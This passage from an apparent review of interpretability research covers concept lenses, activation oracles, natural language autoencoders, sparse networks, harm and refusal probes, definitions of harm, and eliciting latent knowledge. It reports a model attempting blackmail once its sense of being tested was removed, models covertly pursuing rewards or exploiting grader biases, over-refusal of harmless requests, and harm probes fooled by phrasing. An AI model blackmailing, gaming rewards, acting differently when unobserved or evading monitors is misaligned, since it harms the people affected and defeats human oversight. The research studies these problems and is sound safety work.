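The researchers also found directions for concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts. They split each direction into what they call the J-space part, made from a few of the lens's token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in one experiment and about 10–15% in the other. They then swapped each part separately.

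| What the researchers swapped | Swapped-in item reaches the top five when the model names something it has "thought of" | Answer to a two-step question changes as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the token directions for their effect on the model's output. The second column is better evidence that the model reasons with these directions, because the intermediate concept never appears in the answer. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space.

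The same direction can serve several purposes. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swaps were made twice as strong. Failures were most common where the lens had only weakly detected the original concept, especially with number words.

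The lens also detects concepts that affect the model's behaviour without appearing in its output. In a simulated office where Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity for blackmail, the readings included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar concepts, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The model's recognition of the test had therefore influenced its behaviour.

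A reading can also be present without being used, like the checkerboard in the early majority rules. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width, but a character count appeared in the lens only when a question required it.

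This fits what happened when the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero at the heaviest setting, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working.

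Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, while the rest of the network handles automatic processing. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information consciously available in the brain, but take no position on whether the models have experiences. The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks needs more work. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it, but then their conclusion would be true by definition.

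The J-space typically contains about 25 active token directions at a time and explains at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name, such as "prompt injection". It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how they are related. It finds little in the first third of the layers, perhaps because the method doesn't work there, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. Most of the tests used Anthropic's models, though *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

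### Descriptions in sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in sentences, which can express relations that a list of words leaves out. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles trained on a variety of tasks also worked on tasks unlike those they were trained on, and did at least as well as the best existing methods at auditing models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the training data and proposes using better conversations and taking activations from several layers and positions.

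However, an oracle may base its answer on hints in the question instead of on the activations, for example when an investigator asks whether a model represents its user as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids this problem by describing activations without a question.

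A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a set of activations and writes a short description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original activations and the reconstruction. The reward is 0 when the two point in the same direction, −2 when they are at right angles and −4 when they point in opposite directions.

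Both models start as copies of the model under study. Because the untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the pair on summaries of the text that produced the activations. The reconstructions then explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

A poor explanation can still produce a good reconstruction. The reconstructor is a copy of the original model's earlier layers, so if the verbalizer quoted the whole input, the reconstructor could process it again and produce almost the same activations. Mutual information has the same problem, because the text already contains everything the model worked out from it. The descriptions are too short to quote the long passages used in training, but they sometimes quote individual sentences. The two models could also develop a private code. To test for this,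 the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't make them less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. But researchers can only check claims about the text this way, so they can't assume that the same error rates apply to claims about the model's processing.

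Interventions provide a more direct check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations at one position, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering direction. Adding this direction made the model choose odd numbers more often than adding a random one did. This is stronger evidence than their rhyme experiment, in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description changed the end of a poem about half the time. That edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

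In another test, an automated investigator had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator could identify this cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, because it had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them.

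The verbalizer may have succeeded without reading the biases from the activations. It began as a copy of the strange model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the biases, and the activations may only have prompted it to mention them. This matters little for finding out what is wrong with the model, but a great deal for locating a concept in particular activations. Giving the same activations to a verbalizer that lacked this knowledge would help show whether the information came from the activations or from the verbalizer's weights.

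Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed tests with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this test provides little evidence about the largest models.

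After about the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer, even as the reconstructions improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details about period and method contribute too little to the reconstruction, so training replaces them with others that contribute more. A separate reward for true statements reduced the number of false ones, but when the researchers used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

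The descriptions were also of limited use for explaining behaviour. In one test, a misleading mark sometimes caused Qwen to choose a wrong answer, and the researchers removed the mark to check whether the answer changed. Neither longer training nor their improved design made the descriptions better at identifying when the mark had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which natural language autoencoders and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. An accurate description of the current activations may not include what the model would have done with a different prompt.

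### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, keeps most of a Transformer's weights at zero throughout training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are fewer routes to follow from input to output.

One of these networks learned to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Researchers can trace these steps through the connections, much as they can with the logic gates of Miotti and colleagues.

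On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the network did far worse on that task. This rules out the situation in the made-up network with four hidden units, where either of two circuits could produce the right answers alone.

At a given size, a network with more of its weights at zero is worse at predicting text. Larger networks make up some of the difference, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far below the size of the models people use. Even in a small sparse network, a single weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless reports that a substantial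 fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse networks alongside existing ordinary ones, with linear maps called bridges to convert activations from one to the other. A mixture of layers from the two networks can still predict text well. A bridge could let investigators study a readable version of an existing model, but good predictions don't guarantee that both networks work the same way. To test this, investigators would have to change a concept in the sparse network, carry the change across the bridge, and check that the ordinary model responds as they would expect from the sparse circuit.

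## The search for harm in chat models

Researchers knew from the rules of Othello what a board inside the network should contain. To look for harm inside a chat model, they first have to decide what a representation of harm would represent.

### What counts as harm

According to the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a calculation. Its example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

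| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive because of the treatment | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | – | 0 | 10 |

The 20 patients who die after treatment 1 would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, and ten of them would have recovered without it, if it is equally dangerous for everyone. The measure of harm is

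harm = average of max(0, U_default − U_actual)

Here U measures how well off the person is, and the default is the action chosen for comparison, in this case no treatment. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.1. Records of who lived and who died can't distinguish the treatments, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. Calculating harm therefore requires a causal model as well as data.

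It also requires someone to choose the default. Suppose a patient dies because a doctor failed to give the treatment that the guidelines required. If that treatment is the default, the doctor's inaction harmed the patient. A passing stranger who also did nothing didn't harm the patient, because we don't expect strangers to treat patients.

Even a complete causal model and an agreed default may not settle whether an action did harm. Richens and colleagues discuss two cases that show this. In one, Eve is about to steal both of Bob's two dollars, but another thief, Alice, steals one dollar first, which prevents Eve's theft. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice can't stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. Both times, Bob gets the middle of three possible outcomes, which we can score as 2, 1 and 0. If Alice had done nothing, Eve would have acted and Bob would have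 got 0, so the harm is max(0, 0 − 1) = 0. But if we leave out Alice's effect on Eve, Bob would have got 2, and the harm is 1.

Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. The causal model is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which calculation to use. Richens and colleagues conclude that the question "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous, and that investigators have to specify whether they mean direct or total harm.

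Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up worse off than the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation can hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that Eve stole nothing. Alice's theft then counts as harm if the default is that Bob keeps his money. The shooting has the same causal structure, so it also counts as harm unless we set a lower default for Bob, perhaps because he was going to die anyway. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict" harm, which excludes an action if the alternative would have turned out worse. By that standard, Alice didn't harm Bob in either case.

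They give no general rule for choosing the default. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets people state exactly what they disagree about.

The two groups criticise each other's definitions of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who correctly prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. They argue that the doctor harmed the patient, but that Richens and colleagues' calculation gives zero harm if the default action is to follow the guidelines. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural comparison is with no treatment. They also object that Beckers and colleagues' definition is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. Beckers and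 colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

There is no agreed reference structure for harm. Two investigators who know all the facts can still disagree about whether harm occurred, and a message to a chat model contains very few of those facts.

Experimenters instead use prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The labels do not follow either definition closely. One collection, CategoricalHarmfulQA, has categories for weapons and racial hatred, but also for tax planning, political campaigning and adult content. Answering a question about tax planning need not leave anyone worse off. Labels like these seem closer to a list of things a company would not want its chatbot to help with, so a probe that predicts them perfectly has learned to recognise what is on that list.

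### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so in most test sets the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and found that the resulting direction controlled refusal. Other researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness, and they could not have discovered the mistake from their data. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and accepts every harmless one, "harmful minus harmless" and "refused minus accepted" are the same subtraction.

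Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by collecting harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. For example, when a user asked for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company", Llama 3 refused to help, presumably because of the word "sever".

A chat model receives each request followed by a few markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's. Earlier studies had read the activations at the last marker, just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues also read them at the last token of the request. The model can draw on the whole request at both positions.

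They tested Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B as follows:

1. Average the activations over harmful requests that the model refused. Call the result R.
2. Average them over harmless requests that the model accepted. Call this A.
3. Give every exception, with activations h, the score cos(h, R) − cos(h, A). A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

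| Exception | At the end of the request | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | closer to R | closer to A |
| Harmless, but the model refused | closer to A | closer to R |

The exceptions therefore grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the last marker. This held on average for all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring positions, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model.

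Scores varied between individual requests. In Llama 2, many, but not all, of the harmful requests that the model answered still had positive scores at the end of the request. The researchers also used the sign of the score to classify requests as harmful or harmless. This method correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that a model had refused. For harmful requests that a model had accepted, it was correct for 94% in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2.

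Subtracting the averages at each position gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, but steering with either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction in the best layer raised the refusal rate to 94%, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. An experimenter who measured only refusals could easily think the two directions did the same thing.

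### Turning the answer round

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words. After each request they added a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is a typical way to begin a refusal, and "Certainly" is a typical way to begin a helpful reply. A direction that makes the model treat a request as more harmful should now produce "Certainly", while one that only favours words of refusal should produce "No". These are the results for Qwen2:

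| Request | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | add harmfulness | changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | add refusal | mostly stays at "No" |
| Harmless | subtract refusal | tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | subtract harmfulness | changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | subtract refusal | mostly stays at "Certainly" |

A harmless request already gets "No", so the row where the refusal direction leaves this answer unchanged could mean that the direction had no effect. Subtracting the direction from a harmless request is a better test. If the direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it would make the request seem even more harmless, and the answer would stay "No". Instead, the answer moved towards "Certainly", as we would expect if the direction affects the style of the reply.

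Zhao and colleagues tested the two directions somewhat differently. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the tokens, including the question and the final markers. This difference weakens the contrast between the directions but strengthens the evidence about harmfulness. The harmfulness direction acted before the model had processed the question, yet it led to a refusal when the request stood alone and to "Certainly" when the question followed, so it can't simply be promoting a fixed set of words.

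Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question. The wording had to vary because these small models sometimes responded to the original request instead of the question. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof because they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation in newer Llama and Qwen models and in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, and replicated it only in part. At the end of the prompt, harmfulness and refusal were clearly separate in Llama and Gemma but more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with another analysis in the same paper, which found a cosine of 0.05 to 0.17 between the model's two directions in most layers. In Llama, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and was much lower in the late layers, so whether a model "separates" the two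 concepts depends partly on where one measures. These replications compare only the angles between the directions. The evidence that the directions do different things comes from the reply-inversion test.

Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction for each category in CategoricalHarmfulQA. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction. They then took requests from that category, subtracted different harmfulness directions, and counted how often the model answered that the request could not cause harm.

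| Direction subtracted | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The average direction, which one might call "harm in general", was only about half as effective as the specific one. The model may have a general concept of harm that averaging is a poor way to find, or it may treat hateful and sexual material as one kind of thing and political campaigning as another.

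### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same collection of prompts. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the collection's 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probes read the output of the model's attention at every token.

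On held-out data from the same sources, the average accuracy was 0.90. The researchers then combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores, and tested the combination on 100 harmful prompts from another collection and 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy fell to 0.65. The probes misclassified few of the maths problems, but in the early and late layers they missed many of the harmful prompts.

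To see what the probes responded to, Shah and colleagues ran 300 other passages through the model and listed the words with the highest scores. Some made sense, such as "culprit" for employment scams, but "stopped" scored just as high at 0.96. For weapons, "Halifax" scored 0.93 and "the" 0.94, above "terrorism" at 0.88. The activations at a word also carry information about the preceding text, so an alarming sentence may have raised the score for "Halifax". But nine of the ten top words for weapons in one layer were also among the top ten for data theft in another, so whatever these two probes detect is hardly specific to either topic.

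The probes' directions were also nearly parallel. The researchers used singular value decomposition, which first finds the direction that accounts for the most total squared length in a set of vectors. In all but one layer, this direction accounted for at least 95% of the total for the 55 probe directions. If the probe directions have similar lengths, this implies a typical cosine of about 0.95 between them, compared with the 0.6 that Zhao and colleagues reported for one category in another model. Shah and colleagues interpret the dominant direction as a linear representation of harmfulness.

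The harmless baseline could produce such a direction on its own. Suppose the average harmless prompt is at (0, 0, 0, 0) and the averages for three kinds of harm are as follows:

- hate: (10, 1, 0, 0)
- weapons: (10, 0, 1, 0)
- scams: (10, 0, 0, 1)

The three directions from the harmless average are almost parallel, and a single direction accounts for 301/303 of their total squared length, more than 99%. The large first number could stand for harmfulness, but it could equally stand for being a question when the harmless prompts are commands, or for anything else that separates the two collections. If we measure each kind of harm from the average of all three, the first number becomes zero, and describing what is left takes two equally important directions.

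The probes for all 55 kinds of harm use the same small baseline, so each contains the same difference between the two collections of prompts. We should therefore expect a dominant direction whether or not the model has a general concept of harm. A test could train 55 more probes on harmless topics, such as chess or gardening, with prompts in the same style as the harmful ones and the same ten instructions as the baseline. If one direction dominated there too, it would have nothing to do with harm. A better baseline for each probe would be harmless questions on the same subject, such as questions about the history of a weapon instead of how to obtain one.

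The baseline can't fully explain the disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues also compared categories that shared harmless prompts. They read only the last token of each request, whereas Shah and colleagues trained on every token, including many early ones that came before any sign of the request's topic. Features present throughout a prompt, such as its style, would have more influence on probes trained this way.

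Apart from their common part, the 55 directions seem to be mostly noise. Shah and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity and compared the groups with the collection's broader categories. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the average agreement was 0.0003.

### Removing the direction

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were almost as good, with an average accuracy of about 0.87. The researchers suggest that the representation of each kind of harm is too complicated for one direction to capture.

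A simpler possibility is that the two collections differ in length, grammar and vocabulary as well as in subject. Each difference could provide its own direction for separating them, so removing one would leave the others. Held-out prompts from the same collections have the same differences, so they can't expose the problem. The test sets were also tiny, since a tenth of twenty prompts is two. If the researchers divided the data by tokens instead, the test tokens came from prompts that the probe had already partly seen.

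In a more revealing test, Shah and colleagues removed all 55 of these directions in five layers and gave the model 100 harmful requests. The share of safe replies rose from 0.89 to 0.91. If the model had relied on these directions to recognise harm, its replies should have become less safe. The researchers attribute the small effect to the dimensions they had not removed, which their second set of probes had found. But we would also see this result if the probes had picked up something that the model does not use for this purpose, as a probe for the checkerboard would have done in the early majority rules.

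Steering with the dominant direction had a much larger effect. At the strongest settings, an automated classifier judged every reply from Llama safe, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly. In Qwen2, steering reduced the number of unsafe replies but did not eliminate them. These results are useful for making a model safer, but they are weak evidence about what the direction represents. Singular value decomposition finds a line but does not determine which end of it means "harmful". Strong steering could also make replies safe by making them evasive or irrelevant, since the classifier judged only whether they were harmful.

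### What a probe learns from its training set

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested directly whether harm probes learn the difference between two collections of prompts. They trained probes on one harmful and one harmless collection at a time, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. These are results for probes whose harmful examples came from a collection called BeaverTails and whose harmless ones came from Alpaca:

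| Model | Similar prompts | New harmless prompts | New harmful prompts (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% |

The probes classified most of the new harmful prompts as harmless, and using larger models did not help. When trained on a different collection of harmful prompts, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B classified only 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts as harmful.

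Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to any language model. On similar prompts its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The ordinary tests were therefore so easy that a probe's 99% accuracy on them is almost no evidence about the model it reads. But this result does not prove that the probes worked in the same way as the classifier, so the researchers ran a more direct test.

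They used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent and keep the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had the innocent version rephrased. For Llama 3.1 8B and one harmful collection, the results were:

| Prompts | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original harmful prompts | 99.5% |
| Innocent content, original phrasing | 20.6% |
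| Innocent content, new phrasing | 96.0% |

The probe flagged nearly four-fifths of the innocent prompts as harmful until their phrasing changed. It was evidently responding to how the harmful prompts were phrased. It was probably not detecting refusal either, since a chat model has no reason to refuse a question about bread. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process (a running program).

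These experiments are strong evidence about the probes but much weaker evidence about the models, because a probe uses whatever best separates its training examples, even if the activations also contain something closer to harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that was right about most of the harmless questions with alarming words that the models they studied had refused. Those questions came from XSTest, the test set on which Wang's probes did badly. One likely reason the classifier did better is that its harmless examples included other XSTest questions, so alarming words alone no longer separated harmless examples from harmful ones.

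### Why other laboratories found more

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of training a probe on harmful and harmless prompts. They found features for harmful requests in general, which received input from features for specific dangers and contributed to refusal. For example, when a user asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, features for the danger of mixing the two were on the path to refusal. The researchers suggested that the model learns about specific dangers from ordinary text, and that its later training as an assistant combines these into a general concept.

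This picture could reconcile some of the results above. If a request activates both a general direction and a specific one, the average for each category will contain both, so the averages will be similar but not identical. It also fits the finding that subtracting the average direction only partly worked. However, each attribution graph covers only one prompt, so a feature that contributes to the refusals in these graphs may be inactive on other harmful requests.

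Google DeepMind researchers tested this kind of reliability in 2025 by comparing how well linear probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful intent. The linear probes were almost perfect, even on prompts unlike their training data. No single autoencoder feature did nearly as well. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. So a general feature can exist and still be a poor detector, because an autoencoder divides concepts in its own way and leaves out some information in the activations.

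The success of Google DeepMind's linear probes need not contradict the failures that Wang and colleagues reported, because prompts can be "unlike the training data" in different ways. Wang's probes were trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, which could be told apart very well by phrasing, and were then tested on collections with different phrasing. Phrasing is less useful as a shortcut when the training set mixes several styles within both groups. A probe can then generalise well to new prompts without any change in the model.

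Google DeepMind's 2026 work on probes for Gemini, its family of chat models in public use, supports this explanation. The researchers tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all the tokens. If 20 tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 for an input of 100 tokens but only 0.002 for one of 10,000. Probes that respond to the strongest part of the text avoid this dilution, but the researchers found that they also needed varied training data. Pairing the probes with a language model that classifies text improved accuracy while using little computation.

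A company that wants to block misuse can judge a probe by its error rates on the inputs the company expects. Whether the probe detects harm, refusal or a combination of suspicious topics matters little for that purpose. Researchers who claim to have found the model's concept of harm would also need to show that the probe's reading changes when the harm changes and stays the same when only the wording does.

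### Requests, text and consequences

Nearly all of these experiments concern harmful requests, but "harm" can also refer to other things. A moderator who asks a model to classify an abusive post makes a harmless request about harmful text. A model can also do harm when both the request and the text are innocent. Richens and colleagues imagine an investor, Alice, who expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100, and asks an AI assistant to manage her money. The assistant can multiply her investment by 20, which raises the expected return to $2,000. But there is a 16% chance that the return is negative, in which case she loses 20 times as much as she would have without the assistant.

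A representation of harmful requests may not extend to other harmful text. Zhao and colleagues tried their classifier on OpenAI's content-moderation test set, which includes many hateful or violent statements that contain no request. It recognised only 40% of the hateful ones with Qwen2 and 42% with Llama 3. Using a few examples from the same test set raised both figures to over 90%, so the activations did contain the information, but the average of harmful requests gave a poor direction for finding it. The classifier did better with Llama 2, at 82%, although on another test set the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of the safe messages.

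Chua and colleagues found some evidence that the two are connected. They calculated another pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of a model's replies. In all five families, the harmfulness direction for replies partly aligned with the one for requests. The cosine between them was 0.31 in one late layer of Qwen2.5, so they overlap somewhat but still differ a great deal.

Neither result shows whether a model represents the consequences of its own actions. The blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer, because the model could act, and it began to attempt blackmail after the researchers removed its directions for concepts such as "fictional". But those directions concerned whether the situation was real, and the researchers did not identify a representation of what blackmail would do to the victim.

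Researchers could look for such a representation by keeping an agent's action the same and changing its consequences. For example, the agent might delete the same folder with the same command in two simulated offices, only one of which has a backup. If a direction represents harm to the people in the office, the activation along it should differ between the two offices before the agent acts. The difference should remain even when the only sign of the missing backup is a log file that contains no alarming words. If researchers then increased the activation along that direction in the office with a backup, the agent should hesitate or ask for confirmation, while a random change of the same size should have no such effect.

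Simulations also let researchers observe what would have happened otherwise, which the counterfactual account depends on and nobody can observe in a real patient. In a simulated office, researchers can restart from the same moment, have the agent take the default action instead, and see who ends up better off. They would still have to choose the default and decide whose interests count. But they could build cases like those of Alice and Bob, in which the direct harm and the total harm differ, and check which of the two the model's activations follow.

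## The search for what a model knows: finding a concept without trustworthy labels

More varied training prompts can make a harm probe less dependent on phrasing, but people can label only the cases they can judge. Investigators also want to use probes on cases people can't judge, such as a plan with harmful consequences that nobody has noticed. Even if every training label is correct, a probe can fit them by detecting either what is true or what people would say.

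### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor gets the footage right for such actions, its activations presumably encode the fact that the diamond will be gone. The builders therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

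People can train the reporter only on scenes where they are sure of the answer. This training could produce two very different reporters. One, the direct translator, finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into words. The other, the human simulator, infers what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
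|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | the theft | no | no |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | a diamond | no | yes |

The training data contain only scenes like the first two, where both reporters are right, so their losses are equal. If people mislabel some scenes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

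Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and, for each, tried to describe a case, however unusual, in which it would fail. In one remedy, a person tampers with the camera and then labels the footage, which gives correct labels for scenes that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could fit these labels by simulating a very thorough onlooker who checks for every trick people know. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

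The builders could also penalise complexity. This would favour the translator if the rule for finding the right concepts in the predictor is simpler than the simulator's model of how people reason. But if the predictor works with atoms or fields, the rule that turns these into "diamond" may be longer than that model.

A third remedy penalises reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculation, where the predicted footage appears. The translator can answer earlier, as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. But the remedy can fail if the thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and then steals it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the theft will happen is still undecided. A reporter that gives the answer people will believe can therefore answer before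 the translator.

These cases show only that the remedies can fail. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of the same kind. It applies to training methods that don't favor any one system over another if both perform optimally in training. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, such a method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every optimal system simulates the evaluator. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

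### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth inside a network without using any labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
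2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

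L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises a probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is near zero.

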